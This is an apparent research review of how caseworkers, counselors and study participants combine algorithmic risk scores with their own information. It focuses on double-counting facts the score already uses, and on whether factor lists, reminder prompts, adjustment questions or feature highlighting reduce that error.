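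The workers knew that history affected the score and sometimes tried to guess the score before looking. They expected families with many past referrals to score high, and one recalled a family with 29 "priors" as an obvious case. But when the score matched a team's own view, the team took it as support and moved on. "If your decision is supported", one worker said, "you're good." Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a team questioned a score it agreed with.

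This comes close to treating the score as an independent second opinion, even when the score and the team's view are both based on the same long history. The transcripts don't show whether this made anyone more certain, because the teams never stated a probability. A match can also be informative, since the score might have revealed something in the records that the team had missed.

#### History as a reason to ignore the score

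Workers paid much closer attention to scores they disagreed with, and often attributed the disagreement to the tool's reliance on history. They thought this made scores too low for families without a record and too high for families with a long one. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19, partly because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them.

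Such explanations start from a fact about the inputs, but a score that relies on history can still be correct. Take the invented family with a score of 53 percent and a new call about a child left alone. The correct estimate is 73 percent, and a worker who counts the three referrals twice reaches 89. Suppose another worker thinks the score is high only because of history, and subtracts the referrals' contribution of 1.1 before adding 0.9 for the call. Her estimate is 0.10 − 1.1 + 0.9 = −0.1 in log-odds, or 48 percent, which is 25 points too low. That is a larger error than the 16 points from double-counting. An input list could encourage this mistake if workers read "uses past referrals" as a warning about the score.

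The team with the score of 19 may have double-counted. If the model uses the dates and outcomes of past referrals, the 19 already reflects that the concerns were old and had been investigated, so marking it down for those reasons would count them twice. Workers learned in training that the score used past referrals, but that is too general to show which details of a referral the model has. A list of all 460 of the tool's predictors might show this, but no team could read it in a 12-minute discussion.

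Some explanations were also wrong about the inputs. One child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and the parents had a criminal record. A worker correctly said that the tool couldn't take the injury into account because it came from the new report. But the worker also thought the score would have been 1 without the criminal record, although the tool had no criminal-justice data. Another worker explained a low score by saying that the only past event was a single drunk-driving charge, which the tool had no data on either. Others guessed how heavily the tool weighted certain facts, and attributed one high score to "the alcohol". An input list on the screen could have corrected the two errors about criminal history, but it wouldn't have helped with guesses about weights.

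Workers also pointed out that the tool lacked context, and this objection was usually better founded. They knew which callers were reliable, whether a social worker was already visiting the family and whom a child actually lived with. In one case, they thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, while the child was staying with a new step-parent. The score already included the allegations, but the workers had relevant information that the tool lacked, which is a good reason to depart from a score.

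But these arguments nearly always came after the team had decided. Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked key details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker asked colleagues to reconsider some cuts that might have come from scratching, since nobody could rule out abuse. The score led the team to re-examine evidence that the model didn't have, as the model's designers intended.

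Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether higher scores made an investigation more likely and found no significant relationship. But the sample was small and the estimate imprecise. The odds of an investigation could have been three times as high for a child with a score of 20 as for a child with a score of 1. The transcripts are better evidence of how workers reason than of how much the score affected their decisions.

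We can't tell whether better knowledge of the inputs explains Larimer County's better results, because Larimer and Douglas County differ in too many other ways. The order of discussion was different, and the Douglas recordings come from the tool's first months, when staff were still learning to use it. The recordings were also part of a larger randomized trial of the Douglas tool. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children because of COVID-related disruptions and the way it randomized access to the score.

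### What supervisors saw in Northampton County

The Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors had both the score and the standard case records, so they could easily have counted the same facts twice. Unlike in Larimer County, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, and little changed for the other children.

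*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* (LehighValleyNews.com) describes a demonstration of the tool to the county council. An employee types in a case number, and the tool shows a score from 1 to 20 on a dial with five colored bands, from "very low" to "very high". The county's director of human services told the council that the tool considers previous removals, parents' mental health and past referrals, but not race or criminal history. The news report describes no list of reasons for individual scores. In *CSDA contracted to build decision aid tool for Northampton County, PA* (2021), the developers said the tool would produce a single score based on hundreds of pieces of child-welfare data, so the director's examples covered only a small part of its inputs.

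At the time of the demonstration, the tool was on a trial run and front-line screeners did not see the score. If a screener decided not to investigate a report, the file went to a supervisor, who ran it through the tool. If the score was 8 or lower, the supervisor could drop the matter without reading the file. The county may have changed this procedure before or during the randomized trial.

Under that procedure, the risk of double-counting depends on the score. A supervisor who drops a case without opening the file can't count anything in it twice. But she also can't notice information the model lacks, so only the first screener can catch a serious new allegation against a family with a clean record. For scores of 9 or more, the supervisor reads the history after seeing a score that already summarizes it, so she may count it twice.

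Double-counting could explain the extra placements among high-scoring children, but so could correct use of the score, if supervisors had previously underestimated the risk to these children. The later fall in maltreatment referrals favors the second explanation, although some of that fall may have occurred because children in foster care were no longer at home. Like the Larimer trial, this one compared decisions made with and without a score, so it can't show whether knowing the model's inputs made any difference.

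### Prompts about what the model cannot see

A designer can also remind users what the model lacks. For the invented family, the screen might show this message: "This score does not include today's call. Does the call change your view of the risk?" Such a prompt can be much shorter than a list of several hundred inputs, and it directs the worker's attention to the evidence she has to add herself.

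Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this idea in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023). In an online experiment, people made predictions with a model's help, and some saw prompts about relevant "unobservables", which are facts that may affect the outcome but are unavailable to the model. The prompts changed how people combined the model's output with the other information, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. The effects also depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

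One reason may be that a prompt reminds workers of information without indicating how much to adjust for it. A worker who is reminded of the neighbor's call still has to decide whether it should change her estimate by 0.9 in log-odds or, because the same neighbor made the earlier reports, by only 0.47. The reminder will probably help her if she would otherwise ignore the call, but it may make her estimate worse if she was already giving the call too much weight. The prompt also doesn't mention the old referrals, so she might use the call correctly and still count those referrals twice.

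The Douglas County teams thought of information the tool lacked without being prompted, but they raised it mostly to defend decisions they had already made. A reminder of what the tool leaves out might therefore do more good before a team has settled on an answer, as in Larimer County, where workers trained on examples of allegations that should override the score and looked at the score before they deliberated. No trial has compared the two counties' orders with the same tool.

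## What happens when users see the factors behind each score

Only one published experiment comes close to testing whether factor lists stop double-counting. Its designers built the lists from each factor's log-odds contribution, hoping to keep people from counting facts twice. The lists did not make people's estimates measurably more accurate. The designers did not report whether people still adjusted the score for the listed facts, and no other experiment appears to have measured this, so all the other evidence on factor lists is indirect.

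### Adjusting a score for facts it already includes

The experiment followed an earlier one, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), in which people saw a score without a list. Green and Chen recruited 554 online workers in the United States. Each worker read short profiles of 25 arrested people and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or get arrested again if released before trial. Answers ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. A little over half of the workers also saw a risk score.

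The model calculated the score from a defendant's age, type of offense, past arrests, past convictions and past failures to appear in court. The profiles contained the same five facts, along with race and gender, which the model did not use. The profiles came from real cases in which a court had released the defendant, so Green and Chen could check every estimate against what happened.

Participants therefore had almost no private information and hardly any reason to depart from the score, yet they did so in 59 percent of their estimates. Among defendants with the same score, they gave higher estimates to those who were younger, faced a violent charge, or had more past arrests, convictions or failures to appear. Green and Chen call this "double-counting", since the score already included all of these facts.

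On average, participants' adjustments made the estimates worse, so participants were not simply correcting the model. Green and Chen graded each estimate as 1 minus its squared error, so a perfect estimate would get 1. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score by itself averaged 0.807.

Rounding could justify a small part of the adjustments. The screen showed scores to the nearest 10 percent, and a defendant with a long record and a displayed score of 30 percent was more likely to have an exact score of 34 percent than 26 percent. But the displayed score differed from the exact score by at most 5 points, and the smallest change a participant could make was 10 points.

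Averaging would produce the same pattern, and many participants probably did average. Seeing the score moved estimates 61 percent of the way toward it, compared with the estimates of people who had not seen it. Full double-counting would often have pushed estimates past the score, because if a person and a model both rate a defendant as riskier than usual, adding their evidence together gives a higher figure than either. Of the 156 participants who described how they used the score, 79 started from it and adjusted, while 58 made their own estimate first and then took the score into account. The results probably reflect both mistakes, averaging and double-counting.

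Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30 percent of estimates) than for white defendants (22 percent). Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, and once Green and Chen controlled for these records, race itself had no significant effect on the adjustments. Counting the record twice can therefore create a racial gap even when people don't respond to race directly.

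### The same task with a factor list

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested several ways of presenting the score. In the study, 1,156 participants judged defendants and 732 judged borrowers who might fail to repay a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases and was randomly assigned one version of the screen.

One version added a list of factors, partly to show people which facts the model had already used so that they would not count them again. Green and Chen used software that divides a tree model's log-odds among its features, and the screen named each feature that had raised or lowered the log-odds by at least 0.1. This threshold is low, since a contribution of 0.1 changes a 30 percent risk by only about 2 percentage points. The two models had five and seven features, so the list never named more than seven.

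The table gives the average marks on the same scale as before.

| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Profile, score and factor list | no significant difference from score without list | no significant difference from score without list |
| Profile, then score after a first estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
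| Profile and score, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (The model by itself) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

If the list had worked perfectly, it would have raised accuracy a great deal. The borrowers' profiles contained exactly the seven facts that the model used, so a participant who made no further adjustment for them would have repeated the score and matched the model's accuracy. For defendants, accuracy would have risen from 0.774 to about 0.803. Asking people for a first estimate before they saw the score produced less than a third of that gain, and that smaller gain was just large enough to detect (*p* = 0.041). The list clearly did not stop people from making unnecessary adjustments, but it may have reduced them a little, since the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

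Green and Chen also found that participants who saw the list still tended to go above the score for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. If this gap had the same cause as in the earlier experiment, they were still adjusting for past arrests and convictions. But they may also have been reacting to race, which the profiles included and the model did not. By another measure, the list may have helped. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, it raised estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. This difference was significant when people saw only the score, but not when they also saw the list.

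The list did not consistently help people judge when to trust the score, either. Participants judging borrowers relied on the score more when it was more accurate, but those judging defendants relied on it less.

Green and Chen could probably answer the main question with the data they already have. In the earlier experiment, they measured how far people departed from the score for each fact in the profile. They could repeat that analysis for participants with and without the list to see whether the list stopped people from adjusting the score for those facts. They could make an even closer comparison using the threshold, because the same fact can appear on one defendant's list and fall just below the threshold for another.

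The lack of improvement matched older work. Green and Chen cite a 2018 experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people did no better with simple, transparent models than with opaque ones. In another 2018 experiment, Narayanan and colleagues found that varying the explanations people saw didn't change how accurate those people were. Both findings are about how well people perform with a model, so they don't show whether anyone counted a fact twice.

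### Marking a fact as used or making it stand out

A factor list could reduce double-counting by marking a fact as already used, or increase it by making the fact stand out. It could also distract the user from facts that aren't on the list. The table shows how each effect would influence the worker who counts the invented family's three referrals twice. The score is 0.10 in log-odds, and the neighbor's call should add 0.9.

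| Effect of the list | Added again for the referrals | Added for the call | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.9 | 89% |
| Marks the referrals as used | 0 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Makes the referrals stand out | 1.65 | 0.9 | 93% |
| Distracts from the call | 1.1 | 0.45 | 84% |

The correct estimate is 73 percent. A list that distracts the worker from the call moves her estimate from 89 to 84 percent, so the list would look like a success in a study of accuracy. But she still counts the referrals twice, and she now gives too little weight to the call, which is the only new evidence. The opposite can happen to a worker who averages. If she leaves the referrals out of her own estimate, she stops counting them twice but becomes less accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a list has done when people have private information. Green and Chen's participants had almost no private information,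 so their results are easier to interpret than those from a real agency.

### Counselors at a public employment service

The best evidence that a list can make a fact stand out comes from *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), which reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union. Counselors saw a model's estimate of how likely a newly registered person was to stay unemployed for a year or more, shown as a probability and a level of low, medium or high. They could keep the level or replace it with their own, and then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

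The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centers. In three of them, the 79 counselors also saw a list of six factors made with SHAP, while the 77 counselors in the other three did not. For a high risk level, the list showed the six factors that raised the risk most, for a low level the six that lowered it most, and for a medium level three of each. The list covered only a small part of the model, which used 89 features of the person and six of the job center. Counselors usually registered people face to face, so they also had information that the model did not use.

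Wan and colleagues looked for facts on which the counselors and the model disagreed. They inferred the counselors' beliefs from the changes that counselors without the list made to the model's level, rather than asking them. The clearest disagreement was about college education. The model tended to give graduates a higher risk, while counselors tended to lower the level for them.

The main analysis covers 5,728 people whom the model rated as high-risk. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed. Counselors with the list were right less often than those without it, by 3.5 percentage points when a degree was not among the six factors and by about 14 points when it was. These figures are adjusted for differences in the model's score and in the time of registration.

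A counselor who lowers the level because of a degree is reusing a fact that the model already includes. The worker with the three referrals accepts the model's treatment of them as a bad sign and adds their effect again, while the counselor thinks the model counts the degree in the wrong direction. But if a list worked by showing people that the model already included a fact, it should have discouraged both mistakes, and here the decisions got worse.

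Wan and colleagues think that the list drew attention to the disagreement and away from other relevant facts. They point to older psychology experiments in which people treated whatever stood out as a more important cause. The loss of accuracy was also largest when counselors changed the model's level. In those cases, including a degree on the list reduced the share of correct assessments by more than 20 percentage points beyond the list's usual effect. When counselors kept the level, the loss was about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the list may have affected which levels counselors chose to change.

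Counselors seem to have noticed the conflict. A listed degree raised their confidence by 0.17 points on the five-point scale when they kept the high level, and lowered it by 0.16 points when they changed the level. The lower confidence was appropriate, but it didn't prevent the poor decisions.

The choice of baseline alone could create the same conflict for a child-protection worker. If the agency compares the invented family with families that have long histories, the list shows the family's three referrals as *lowering* the score by 0.5. A worker who sees this as an obvious mistake might add the 0.5 back and raise her estimate from 53 to 65 percent, although the score was right.

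#### How strong this evidence is

Each group had only three job centers, so a local difference in how counselors treat graduates could produce a similar result. The experiment also continued into the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed who stayed unemployed. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that in other circumstances, counselors' beliefs might contain useful information that a model lacks.

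The method for inferring those beliefs also has a weakness. Counselors can lower a high level but can't raise it, so any fact that leads the model to choose "high" will tend to coincide with downward changes, even if counselors have no opinion about it. This could explain some of the apparent disagreement about graduates, but probably not all of it, because a degree was by far the strongest predictor of a downward change and had only a modest effect on the model's level.

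The study also can't measure double-counting in the strict sense. Counselors chose one of three levels rather than giving a probability, and nobody recorded what they would have chosen without the model. The outcomes show that their decisions got worse when the list included a degree, but not how much weight counselors gave the degree.

#### When the list matches what counselors believe

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, looked at agreement instead of conflict. It identified seven features that best predicted the counselors' final levels, including age and a welfare payment called the social integration subsidy. Seeing the list raised confidence by 0.28 points more when it contained at least four of these features than when it contained none. The difference between lists with at least four and lists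 with up to two was only 0.03 points.

Similarly, they found that counselors who raised the model's level were more confident if the list included at least two of the facts that usually led counselors to go higher. A caseworker might likewise see "three earlier referrals" on the list and feel surer about going above the score, even though the score already includes them.

But the researchers recorded only which features appeared on a list, not whether they raised or lowered the risk. When the model's level was low, the list contained only factors that lowered it. Some counselors may therefore have raised the level with more confidence while looking at a list of reasons why it was low. A familiar fact might have made them more confident just because it was familiar. Higher confidence isn't necessarily a mistake, and the researchers did not check in this analysis whether the more confident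 assessments were less accurate.

### Experiments that measured something else

House prices are a simpler setting because participants can see everything the model uses. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, showed 236 people houses described by ten features, such as floor area and energy efficiency, along with a model's price estimates. Some also saw how important each feature was to the estimate, which is close to a factor list. Others saw counterfactual explanations, which describe how a house would have to differ for the model to give a different price.

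People who saw the importance of each feature made slightly smaller errors than people without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.163). Errors fell significantly only with counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values for each feature. None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting the model's output for a new house.

Participants had no private information about a house beyond general knowledge of the housing market. Double-counting would therefore have shown up as, for example, pricing houses with a large floor area above the model's estimate. Röber and colleagues measured how close people came to the true price but did not analyze which features led them to depart from the model's estimate.

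In the last part of the experiment, people chose between relying on the model and making their own estimate. Half of the time, the researchers hid three of the ten features from them, so the model had information that they lacked. This is the opposite of a caseworker having a new report that isn't in the model's data. When features were hidden, people chose the model more than half the time, whether or not they had been getting explanations. This part can't reveal double-counting, because people chose one estimate or the other instead of combining them.

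Factor lists could cause double-counting by revealing features that the worker didn't know about. A worker who hasn't read a family's file might learn about its three referrals from the list and go above the score because of them, although the score already includes them. Workers who have only a few minutes for each case are the most likely not to have read the file, and also the most likely to want a list.

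#### Explanations in sentences

Some systems now use language models to turn SHAP contributions into a short text, which could be easier to read than a chart. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such texts on predictions of a French household's weekly electricity use. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, such as judging how far off a prediction was. On that task, accuracy was 41.7 percent with the SHAP contributions and the model's general error rates, and 39.2 percent when the text was added. The difference could easily be due to chance.

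The texts did increase confidence, but so did texts with no useful content, which suggests that the presence of an explanation was enough. When the researchers gave the model unusual inputs that made its predictions unreliable, the texts seemed to make the problem harder to notice.

Lukassen and colleagues, however, used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for non-expert human readers. Both were old models by 2026, and their confidence may respond to text differently from a caseworker's. They also had no private information and did not adjust the predictions, so double-counting could not occur. The experiment is mainly a reason not to judge explanations by how well they read, because these texts came from a method that had been rated highly for clarity and plausibility.

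In an experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021), people given SHAP or LIME explanations were less accurate than people who had only the raw data. In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the results overall.

#### Helpfulness and potential value

The Sibyl test with child-welfare screeners, described earlier, had the most relevant participants of these studies, but it mainly measured whether they found the list helpful. Screeners could rate a list highly because it saved time or gave them a reason for a decision they had already made, and neither would reduce double-counting. To detect double-counting, the researchers would have needed the screeners' risk estimates for families with the same score but different listed factors.

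An explanation can also help people in a way that works against the goal of preventing double-counting. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two experiments in which an AI helped people spot deceptive texts or judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most of the possible benefit of an explanation came from helping people get more out of the text they were judging. Compared with having only the AI's prediction, ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10 percent in the first experiment and 15 percent in the second.

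That kind of benefit comes from using shared information more. To avoid double-counting, however, a worker has to set that information aside unless she has a reason to think the model misjudged it. The same list may therefore be good for teaching someone what to look for in a file but bad for someone about to add her own judgment to the score.

### Reading too much into a list

Even users who understand a list can draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested this with explanations of a model that predicts diabetes. Readers marked statements about the model "true", "false" or "cannot tell". One statement was that body mass index and blood glucose were the most influential factors in a person's result. The correct answer was "cannot tell", because the explanation didn't include that information. The study found that people read into explanations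 information that the explanations didn't give.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) did a similar test with credit scores. In one example, the AI system gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31 and declined the application. Participants then answered questions such as whether the score would rise or fall if Alex had more loans, whether paying on time more often would raise other applicants' scores, and whether the explanation contained enough information to answer such questions. A list of contributions for one applicant doesn't answer the first two questions, though a reader could easily think it does.

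Neither study had people adjust a score, so neither could detect double-counting. But reading too much into a list could also mislead a worker who is trying to avoid double-counting. Suppose the average family has 0.8 earlier referrals, and she reads "three earlier referrals: +1.1" as meaning that this family's score would have been 1.1 lower with none. In a logistic regression, the right figure is 1.5, because the 1.1 is measured from the average, not from zero. If she subtracts 1.1 to set the referrals aside and judge the rest of the case herself, she'll start from the wrong number.

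Generalizing from one case to another could help her. If she sees referrals on this family's list, she may correctly assume that the model uses them for every family. She would then be less likely to double-count a single referral that is left off the next family's list because it falls below the threshold. But generalizing could also mislead her about whether referrals raise or lower the score, since having no earlier referrals lowers it. To use the lists well, she has to generalize about which facts the model uses, but not about how they affect the score.

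### Showing what the user has overlooked

An ordinary factor list explains the whole score, including the parts that a worker already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, developed a list that instead explains what the score adds to people's own judgment. They start by defining the value of that addition:

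added value = best result possible with the person's decision and the score − best result possible with the person's decision alone

If someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has already looked at the clouds, a forecast that only repeats what the clouds showed adds nothing, however accurate it is. The distinction between stand-alone and new evidence in the radiology experiment is similar, since the AI's prediction often contained much that the radiologist had already seen.

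Guo and colleagues calculate the added value from past cases with known outcomes and the decisions people made in them. They assume that any fact people used will be detectable in their decisions. They adapt SHAP to show how each feature of a case affects the added value instead of the score. For the invented family, an ordinary list would put the three referrals first. If workers usually take referrals into account but overlook siblings in care, the new list could put the sibling first.

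In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues compared people who saw an AI's predictions with no explanation, with ordinary SHAP, or with ordinary SHAP and the new list. Compared with people working without the AI, those who saw both lists reduced their errors the most. This is the most encouraging result for factor lists, but it doesn't show that people double-counted less. They may have made better use of facts they had overlooked while still counting the familiar ones twice, especially since the ordinary list was still on screen.

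The new list also depends on what people *usually* overlook. A worker who had already noticed the sibling in care would still see it at the top of the list, and might take that as a reason to count it again.

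## Designs that ask users only for what the model lacks

A factor list leaves the worker to combine the score with her own information, and that is when double-counting happens. An agency could instead ask her only for what she knows that the model doesn't, and let software add her answer to the score. Other designs drop the score, or base the recommendation on how people are likely to respond to it.

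### Asking for an adjustment

Companies that feed human judgment into an algorithm have traditionally asked people for a direct forecast, such as how many units a shop will sell. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking instead for a "private information adjustment", the amount by which the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use.

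Suppose a shop manager knows that a nearby school is about to order 60 extra units. To forecast demand directly, she has to estimate ordinary demand from past sales and then add 60. If she estimates ordinary demand at 80 one day and 110 another from the same sales figures, her forecasts are 140 and 170. The algorithm predicts 100 from past sales, so the company would conclude that her private information adds 40 units one day and 70 the other. If the company instead asks her how much to adjust the algorithm's prediction, she says 60 both times.

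The benefit comes from removing her inconsistency, not her bias. If she always put ordinary demand at 80, software could learn from past cases to add the missing 20. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the two questions work equally well for perfectly consistent people, and that asking for the adjustment works better when people make random errors. Its advantage grows with the random error in how people use data the algorithm also has, and shrinks with the random error in how they use their private information.

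A simplified version of the model, with invented figures, shows why. Suppose the manager's private information should change the forecast by a different amount for each product, with a standard deviation of 20 units, and the algorithm is right about everything else. Software gives her answers the weight that worked best in the past. The table shows the typical error of the combined forecast. Without her answers, the typical error would be 20 units.

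| Her random error with past sales | Her random error with private information | Error after a direct forecast | Error after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 30 | 17.5 | 16.6 |

In the last row, she is so bad at valuing her private information that the choice of question hardly matters.

Ibrahim and colleagues found support for these predictions in experiments with students and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. They did not test professionals. Their method assumes that people can separate what only they know from what the algorithm knows, so users would need at least a list of the algorithm's inputs.

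Ibrahim and Kim (2019), in *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, used hospital data and physicians' forecasts to predict how long operations would take. Models that combined the two did better than models that used only one, so the physicians knew something that the data missed. But the physicians gave direct forecasts, and the study doesn't show whether they could have reported only what the data missed.

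The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US chain of car-parts stores. Letting people adjust the forecasts used by the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92 percent on average. The gains were larger for products with little sales history, where people are perhaps most likely to have information the algorithm lacks. This design is close to asking people for an adjustment, since they change an input and the software calculates the order. But the experiment did not test whether people do better when they adjust only for information the algorithm lacks.

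### Steering people away from averaging

In the third experiment of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop people from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's. They encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of private information, and prediction error fell by 34 percent. A shop manager who followed this approach would leave the prediction for the first product at 100 units and raise the second to 160, the best prediction for each.

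Telling people which features the algorithm used had reduced error by 25 percent. The 25 and 34 percent reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide, but it could matter in practice. In the worst case from the first experiment, a 25 percent cut would leave error 21 percent higher than it would be without averaging, while a 34 percent cut would leave it 6 percent higher.

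A manager who double-counted past sales would also improve if she followed this approach, because past sales are not private information. The overall fall in error doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less double-counting. As with input lists, it is unclear how well the result carries over to child protection.

### The same question about a family

For the invented family with a score of 53 percent, the screen could display this question: "Leave aside the family's record. How many times more common are calls like today's among children we later remove than among children we don't?" If the worker answers 2.5, the software adds the logarithm of that number, 0.9, to the score's log-odds and reaches the correct 73 percent. The table compares this with the results when workers judge the call's weight correctly but combine the evidence themselves.

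| What the worker does with the score | Her own estimate | Estimate if software adds her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the three referrals again | 89% | 73% |
| Averages it with her own view | 49% | 73% |
| Subtracts the referrals as "only history" | 48% | 73% |

The method doesn't help a worker who misjudges the call. If she thinks such calls are six times as common among children the agency later removes, the estimate is 87 percent, almost as high as with double-counting. Software could learn to correct a consistent exaggeration. If workers' past adjustments had been twice as large as they should have been, the software could halve her adjustment and return the estimate to 73 percent. But the agency would need to wait up to two years for each outcome, and its own decisions would affect those outcomes.

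Many workers would also struggle with a question about ratios, given that most of the machine-learning practitioners in the study by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ignored or misused base rates. Options such as "a little more worrying than usual" would be easier, but the agency would have to work out how much weight to give each option.

A worker can also count the referrals twice through her answer about the call. If she is convinced that the true risk is about 89 percent, she can reach that figure by saying that such calls are seven times as common. Asking her about the call before she sees the score or the record would make this harder. Larimer County teams already heard the allegation read aloud before they looked up the family, so the question could come then.

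However, a worker who is asked early hasn't read the record yet, so she can't know whether the same neighbor made all three earlier reports. If so, the call is worth only 0.47 and the correct estimate is 64 percent. Designers could add a follow-up question about whether anything in the record changes what the call means. She might then reduce her adjustment, or she might add the referrals again.

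Telling workers to leave aside the record can also exclude useful information. If the worker knows that one of the three referrals was a false report by a parent in a custody fight, she should subtract roughly 0.5, which gives 62 percent after the call. It would be better to ask her for any information the model lacks, including facts about items in the record.

A mistake in the score itself is harder to fix this way. If the model gives referrals too little weight and the correct estimate is 81 percent, a worker who answers the question perfectly still arrives at 73 percent. In Allegheny County, screeners' access to the records apparently helped them resist incorrect scores displayed because of a technical fault. An agency that accepted only adjustments for private information would lose this protection unless workers could also report a score that looked wrong.

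The question would add a step to every case, although it might save some of the roughly three minutes that Douglas County teams spent on each family's past. Workers were not asked for this kind of adjustment in any of the child-protection trials described earlier.

### Highlighting facts without a score

If the screen shows no score, a worker can't double-count facts that the score already includes. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that reads a whole file and shows the user a few facts from it, chosen separately for each case. The user then makes the decision. Guo and Spiess argue that people can check these facts and combine them with what they know more easily than they could with a single prediction.

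The difficulty is that the choice of facts is itself information. Guo and Spiess define two types of user by what they believe about the rest of the file:

sophisticated user: chance of the rest, given the facts shown and the rule that chose them

naive user: chance of the rest, given only the facts shown

Suppose the screen has room for one fact. It shows that a sibling is in care if that is true, and the child's age otherwise. For one family, it shows that the child is under a year old. A sophisticated worker concludes that no sibling is in care, because the screen would have shown it. If 10 percent of families have a sibling in care, whatever the child's age, a naive worker still thinks there is a 10 percent chance of one and slightly overestimates the risk.

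A designer who expected sophisticated users could take advantage of this. For example, the tool could show the child's age if the parents have turned down help before, and the number of referrals if they haven't. A sophisticated worker would learn both the fact on the screen and whether the parents had turned down help, but a naive worker would learn only the fact on the screen, which might not be the more useful one. Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for sophisticated users can do arbitrarily badly with naive users, compared with the best rule for naive users. Finding the best rule for sophisticated users is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

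They therefore recommend designing for naive users. The computation is manageable if the number of facts is limited, and a sophisticated user will do at least as well as a naive one with the same rule. But sophisticated users may do much worse than they would with a rule made for them.

The employment counselors studied by Wan and colleagues saw lists for high-risk people that showed only factors that raised the risk. A counselor who forgot this could have made the naive mistake of taking six worrying facts as typical of the whole file.

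Guo and Spiess tested their approach in a simulation with about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Using software to choose up to ten facts for each home cut the simulated users' loss, a measure of their errors, by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. Showing ten well-chosen facts also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

True facts can mislead, so more information can make a user's guess worse. Large houses are usually expensive, so hiding the size of a large but cheap house could improve the guess. In the basic model, the software can identify such cases because it has all the information that determines the right answer. A risk model can only estimate whether the agency will remove a child, so at best it could select facts that move the worker toward that estimate. A worker who also had the file open would then see those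 facts twice, much as she does with a factor list.

No people took part in the simulation. The basic model also assumes that users know how the facts usually go together and see only the highlighted ones, but workers who can open the file, such as those in Larimer County, can see more. Under this design, they would also lose the model's summary of the record and have to weigh the chosen facts themselves.

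### Evidence with the recommendation hidden

Another design shows how strongly each fact counts for or against every possible answer, but not which answer the model predicts. Supporters call it "evaluative AI" because people use it to evaluate their own hypotheses. Le, Miller and colleagues tested it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) by asking 302 online participants whether houses had a low, medium or high price.

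Participants saw six features of each house, including its age and location. For each feature, the software calculated a weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one for the neighbor's call.

Le and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three screens. The first showed the price range the model recommended and the evidence for and against it. The second showed the same evidence but hid the recommendation, so participants weren't told which price range the evidence was about. The third, the evaluative screen, also hid the recommendation but showed the evidence for all three price ranges.

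For each of 12 houses, participants divided 100 points among the three ranges to show how likely each range was. Le and colleagues measured the squared error of the probability that a participant gave to the chosen answer, so lower scores are better.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
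| Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Rejected the model's answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

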